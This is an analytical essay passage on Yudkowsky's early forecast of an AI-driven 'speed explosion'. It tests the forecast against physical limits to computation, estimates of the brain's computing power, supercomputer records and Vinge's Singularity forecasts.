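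In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the formula to one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. If all the mass were available as energy, its 9 × 10^16 joules would allow 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. He used the rate for switching back and forth between two states. The rate for long sequences of states is half that, a difference of one doubling.

Going from 10^17 to 5.4 × 10^50 takes about 112 doublings. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the 112th would have to happen in 2.4 × 10^-26 seconds. Light covers less than a hundredth of the width of a proton in that time, so signal delay would have stopped the schedule long before then.

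Lloyd's number is also a total for all the parts of the computer. Dividing the energy among more parts slows each one and leaves the total unchanged. In his litre computer, a bit could flip about ten billion times in the time a signal took to cross from one side to the other, so nearly all the work would have to happen in parallel. The computer could work as one fast chain of steps only if its kilogram of matter were compressed into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres.

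Cooling the computer would also be hopeless. Its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run below the maximum speed the laws of physics allow.

His second estimate, for ordinary solid matter, assumes one bit on each atomic nucleus and about 10^15 operations a second on each bit. That gives 10^40 operations a second for the kilogram, or 76 doublings from 10^17. Sandberg gives the same switching rate as the maximum for molecules, because faster switching involves more energy than the bonds holding them together. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Only an almost perfectly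 reversible computer could approach 10^40 operations a second.

### Expanding into space

A civilization that had reached the limit for a kilogram could still use more kilograms, but Bostrom points out that this wouldn't sustain even ordinary exponential growth. If nothing travels faster than light, after *t* years a civilization can have reached at most a sphere *t* light-years in radius. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of time, so the matter available grows at most that fast.

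The volume doubles each time *t* grows by 26 per cent. After 100 years of expansion, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 1,000 years it takes 260. Because the doublings get further apart, any quantity that grows exponentially eventually overtakes the volume.

An expedition couldn't reach the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, in the four years Yudkowsky's argument allows. Using the whole mass of the solar system instead of one kilogram would allow about 100 more doublings of total computing power. The extra mass wouldn't speed up any single mind, because a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about eight hours to cross Neptune's orbit.

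Bostrom thought Moore's law would stop being a useful guide long before computers reached the ultimate limits. In 1997 he expected it to remain useful for perhaps fifteen more years. He expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its own physical limit in about 2007.

### How much room is left

People who take the speed explosion seriously usually accept that physics rules out infinite speed. Chalmers, for example, accepts this but doubts that human thought is anywhere near the limits. Kurzweil, in the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), calls the limits "decidedly finite" but says they may look infinite to us for all practical purposes. He puts a one-kilogram "cold" computer at 10^42 operations a second, a hundred times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, and the whole universe at 10^90. Starting from 10^17 operations a second, speed could double only about 242 times before reaching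 his figure for the universe.

The reply is good, but people often support it with the wrong numbers. Lloyd's and Kurzweil's totals show how many minds a lump of matter might run. The table on heat is a better guide to the speed of one mind, and it allows about 23 doublings instead of 76 or 112. That is still a large speedup, since at ten million times human speed a researcher would do a century of thinking in just over five minutes.

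In October 1997, Ramez Naam suggested on the Extropians' list that physics should at least limit what superintelligences could do. Yudkowsky refused to accept any limit. He answered that matter with negative mass could prevent a dense computer from collapsing into a black hole, that general relativity made the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary", and that a clever being might calculate with infinitely precise numbers. He also asked "Whose theory?" when he noticed that he had mentioned a theoretical maximum himself.

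Our physics may well be incomplete, but nobody has found negative mass or a way to compute with infinite precision. Yudkowsky's researchers would also have only 44 subjective years to discover the new physics and build computers that used it before signal delay became a problem, after 22 doublings.

In practice, more ordinary limits would slow the researchers first. Making a wafer takes longer than the three months allowed for the fourth doubling. If the researchers could avoid the factories, clock speed would limit them next, since at today's frequencies a brain-like program could run at most roughly 4,000 times as fast as a human.

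Power could be a limit at about the same point. Current AI chips use about 10^-12 joules for a simple arithmetic operation. At 10^17 operations a second, a mind running at human speed would need 100 kilowatts, and one running a million times as fast would need 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large power stations. More efficient chips would need less. According to Sandberg's blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the energy per operation has been halving about every 1.6 years. Another 28 halvings would bring it down to Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Probably only about 18 of those are achievable, because one multiplication takes something like a thousand smaller steps, most of which lose information.

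The power needed to run one very fast researcher depends heavily on how much computing a mind needs. A mind running at 4,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in a little over two hours. With current chips, it would use 400 megawatts if a mind at human speed needs 10^17 operations a second, which is Yudkowsky's figure, but only 400 kilowatts on Moravec's figure of 10^14.

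## The 2021 date and what happened

The amount of computing a mind needs also determines when Yudkowsky's four years begin. In the essay's opening summary, he tells readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. He says the numbers match in 2021, but doesn't give them there.

### Where 2021 comes from

Papworth copied this line in October 2005, probably from the version Yudkowsky dated May 2001, but it isn't clear when Yudkowsky first wrote it. The passage of the essay that Hanson quoted in 1998 has a different date for human equivalence, around 2035.

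The figures in the *Fortune* letter do produce 2021. Yudkowsky put the computers of November 1996 at 10^12 operations a second and the brain at 10^17, a difference of 16.6 doublings. At eighteen months each, the doublings end in late October 2021.

This leaves out the runaway, for which the letter allows three more years. So 2021 was most likely the year Yudkowsky expected hardware to match a brain, with infinite speed a few years later. People often report 2021 as his date for the Singularity, as the discussion-group post *Singularity 2017* does. The summary encourages that reading, because right after the date he says he'd like to "do it sooner".

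The summary gives a doubling time of two years, but at that pace the letter's figures lead to early 2030, not 2021. Yudkowsky may have calculated the date using eighteen months and never updated it. The table shows the brain estimate each doubling time would require to give a date of mid-2021, starting from 10^12 in November 1996.

| Doubling time | Does 2021 include the runaway? | Brain estimate required, in operations a second |
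|---|---|---|
| 18 months | no | 9 × 10^16 |
| 18 months | yes, three years | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2 years | no | 5 × 10^15 |
| 2 years | yes, four years | 1.3 × 10^15 |

Only the first row comes close to a brain estimate that Yudkowsky gave. But he could also have started from May 2001, when the fastest supercomputer did about 7 × 10^12 operations a second. Doubling every eighteen months, that speed would have reached 10^17 around the start of 2022. So we can't tell from the date which version of the essay he calculated it for.

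### How far another brain estimate moves the date

If the starting speed is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time. The doubling time itself matters more. With 16.6 doublings to go, changing it from eighteen months to two years delays the date by more than eight years.

The predicted date depends most on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec's first figure, from his comparison with the retina, was 10^13, a ten-thousandth of Yudkowsky's. That is a difference of 13 doublings, or about 27 years at two years each. If both start from the same 1996 computers, human equivalence arrives in 2003 with Moravec's figure and in 2030 with Yudkowsky's.

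Other writers had the same difficulty. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom used a lower figure of 10^14 and an upper figure of 10^17. The lower figure gave a date between 2004 and 2008 and the upper a date between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether computing power doubled every twelve or every eighteen months. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the science writer Damien Broderick describes optimists who thought computers needed to be only a hundred or a thousand times better. Others thought each brain cell does much of the computing itself, which would make the brain another million times as powerful. A factor of a million is twenty doublings, so it delays the date by thirty to forty years.

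More research hasn't narrowed the range much. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on how much computing it takes to match the brain. One of his methods was to count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate how much computing each one represents, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Another used Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, so if every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that there was less than a 10% chance it takes more than 10^21.

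His 10^15 is a hundredth of Yudkowsky's figure, but even a well-informed reader in 2020 had to allow for anything from 10^13 to 10^21. That range spans 27 doublings, or more than half a century at two years each, and a forecast that names a single year leaves out nearly all of that uncertainty.

### The supercomputer record

The standard ranking of supercomputers uses their measured speed at solving a large set of equations. The table compares the record holders with the brain estimates.

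| Operations a second | Whose estimate | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1997 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| 10^17 | Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's upper figure | Summit, 2018 |
| 2 × 10^19 | detailed simulation of neurons | none by the end of 2025 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" | none by the end of 2025 |

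The figure for detailed simulation comes from a postscript that Bostrom added in 2005, when a Swiss project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons on a machine doing 2.3 × 10^13 operations a second. He scaled this up to a whole brain. His total is right for about 10^10 neurons, but it would be ten times higher with the 10^11 he assumes elsewhere in the paper.

So computers reached 10^17 operations per second about three years earlier than the letter's figures implied. In 2021 the fastest machine, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 4.4 × 10^17, over four times Yudkowsky's figure for a brain. The record speed doubled about every fifteen months between 1997 and 2018, but growth then slowed to nearly two years per doubling until late 2025, when the American machine El Capitan held the record at 1.8 × 10^18.

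Most of this increase was not the kind of speed that the doubling argument requires, because it came from adding processors. Fugaku did about 400,000 times as many operations a second as the record holder of mid-1997, but it had about a thousand times as many processors. Each processor was only about 400 times as fast, which is one doubling every 2.7 years. In November 1996 Eugene Leitl had rejected Yudkowsky's claim that computer power doubles every two years. He argued that progress was already levelling off and would jump once massively parallel machines became common. Total power never levelled off, but much of its growth did come from parallelism, as he predicted.

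The ranking also understates the computing power available for AI, because it requires calculations with 64-bit numbers and AI programs work well with much less precise ones. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip, does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A hundred of them match Yudkowsky's estimate for the human brain and cost a few million dollars. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. He estimated that this takes 10^14 operations a second, and a graphics card that sold for 1,600 dollars in 2022 could do about that many.

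If matching a brain's raw computing power counted as human equivalence, Yudkowsky's four years would have started with Summit in 2018 and ended in 2022.

### Hardware that no program could use

The doubling argument starts with AIs that do research as well and as fast as people. The 2021 calculation estimates only when someone will own a computer that could run such an AI, if anyone knew how to write it. Hanson's objection that computer power isn't smartness therefore applies to Yudkowsky's date, even if it doesn't apply to his doubling schedule.

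Yudkowsky soon agreed that an AI might need more or less computing power than a human brain. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, he guessed that a first, clumsy AI might need a hundred times the power of a brain, because we don't know how brains wire themselves and would imitate them badly. If human programmers turned out to be better designers than evolution, a tenth of a brain's power might be enough. The two guesses are about ten doublings apart, and the power of the brain itself is also uncertain.

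By September 1999, Yudkowsky was no longer using hardware to set the date. When someone on the Extropians' list asked where his figure of 2020 came from, he replied that it was how long AI researchers would take to "think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. He wanted it done by 2005. His *The Plan to Singularity* sets a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, as a deadline for beating dangerous nanotechnology rather than as the most likely date. So the 2021 date in the essay's summary was never his plan.

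Yudkowsky argued against such calculations much later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). There he imagines a conversation with Moravec, who extends the trend in computing power and expects human-level AI around 2010, when computers reach 10^13 operations a second. Human-level AI didn't arrive with those computers. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a program needn't use computing power the way a brain does, so the brain's consumption is a poor guide to what an AI will need. He compares Moravec's method to predicting that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. The essay appeared in December 2021, about a month after the date his 1996 figures had produced.

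The comparison with watts is too strong, because more computing power has made AI programs better in a way that more electricity alone would not. Moravec's 1998 paper argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' hardware does, and Bostrom quotes his explanation of why AI seemed stuck for so long. Between the 1960s and about 1990, computers got far cheaper, but AI budgets shrank just as fast, so researchers kept using machines with roughly the power of an insect's brain. Developments since then support Moravec's argument more than Yudkowsky does. The method that trains today's neural networks was well known by the late 1980s, but it didn't begin to beat other methods at recognising pictures until 2012, when researchers ran it on graphics chips and trained it on a very large number of pictures.

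The early estimates mostly left out training. They covered the computing needed to run a mind, but someone also has to produce the mind, which for neural networks means running the program repeatedly while adjusting it. A thirty-year-old has been alive for about a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 10^24 operations. OpenAI used about a third as many to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was far less capable than an adult researcher.

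A newborn's brain also starts with what evolution built into it. In another report for Open Philanthropy in 2020, Ajeya Cotra considered several possible amounts of training computation, from about 10^24 operations for one human lifetime to about 10^41 for the whole evolution of nervous systems. That range spans 17 factors of ten, or about 56 doublings, which is much larger than the disagreement over the brain's own speed. Her report was the main target of Yudkowsky's 2021 essay. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute, thought Moravec had predicted processing power almost exactly right. If anything, Moravec was too cautious, since he predicted 2010 for a figure that the Earth Simulator passed in 2002.

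### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge's 1993 forecast relies less on matching the brain. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that within thirty years we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. Counted from the symposium, the thirty years ended in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 could write essays and short programs, but it could not run a research project on its own.

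This was wrong as a forecast that superhuman intelligence would exist by then. Whether we had the "means" is harder to say, because we may have had sufficient hardware without knowing what to run on it. *Technological Singularity*, another version of the same paper (Vinge, 1993), also gives a more careful range of 2005 to 2030. Vinge added it because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results in thirty years. I. J. Good, for instance, had thought that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

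Vinge also thought that devising the software would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", in which case machines would become self-aware only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. That was a better guess than the date when computing power matches the brain's. But his forecast is hard to check for another reason. He also counted networks of people and computers, or people closely linked to computers, as possible forms of superhuman intelligence, and thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

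In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge considered how the Singularity might fail to happen. He suggested that the most software can achieve might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of hardware power would add the same fixed amount. He listed signs to watch for, such as large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law.

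Part of this describes current AI quite well, since scores on the Epoch index have followed a logarithmic law of this kind. But demand for hardware rose instead, as companies bought chips far faster than Moore's law made them cheaper, and scores kept rising. Under a logarithmic law, progress stops only if people stop paying for the doublings. The law also describes only one particular scale, and the same number of points might be worth much more to a laboratory at one level than at another.

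In 2021 the best-known language model was still GPT-3, which could write a plausible page of text and then contradict it on the next. In June of that year GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of a program. Five years later Anthropic's models write most of the company's code, but people still set the direction and rescue projects when the models get stuck.

Yudkowsky's schedule therefore hasn't started, even though hardware passed his threshold years ago. Its first condition is an AI that can replace a human researcher. The missed date is evidence against predicting AI from the brain's processing power, but until such an AI exists, it can't show how quickly one would improve the computers it runs on. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 is still more than three years away.
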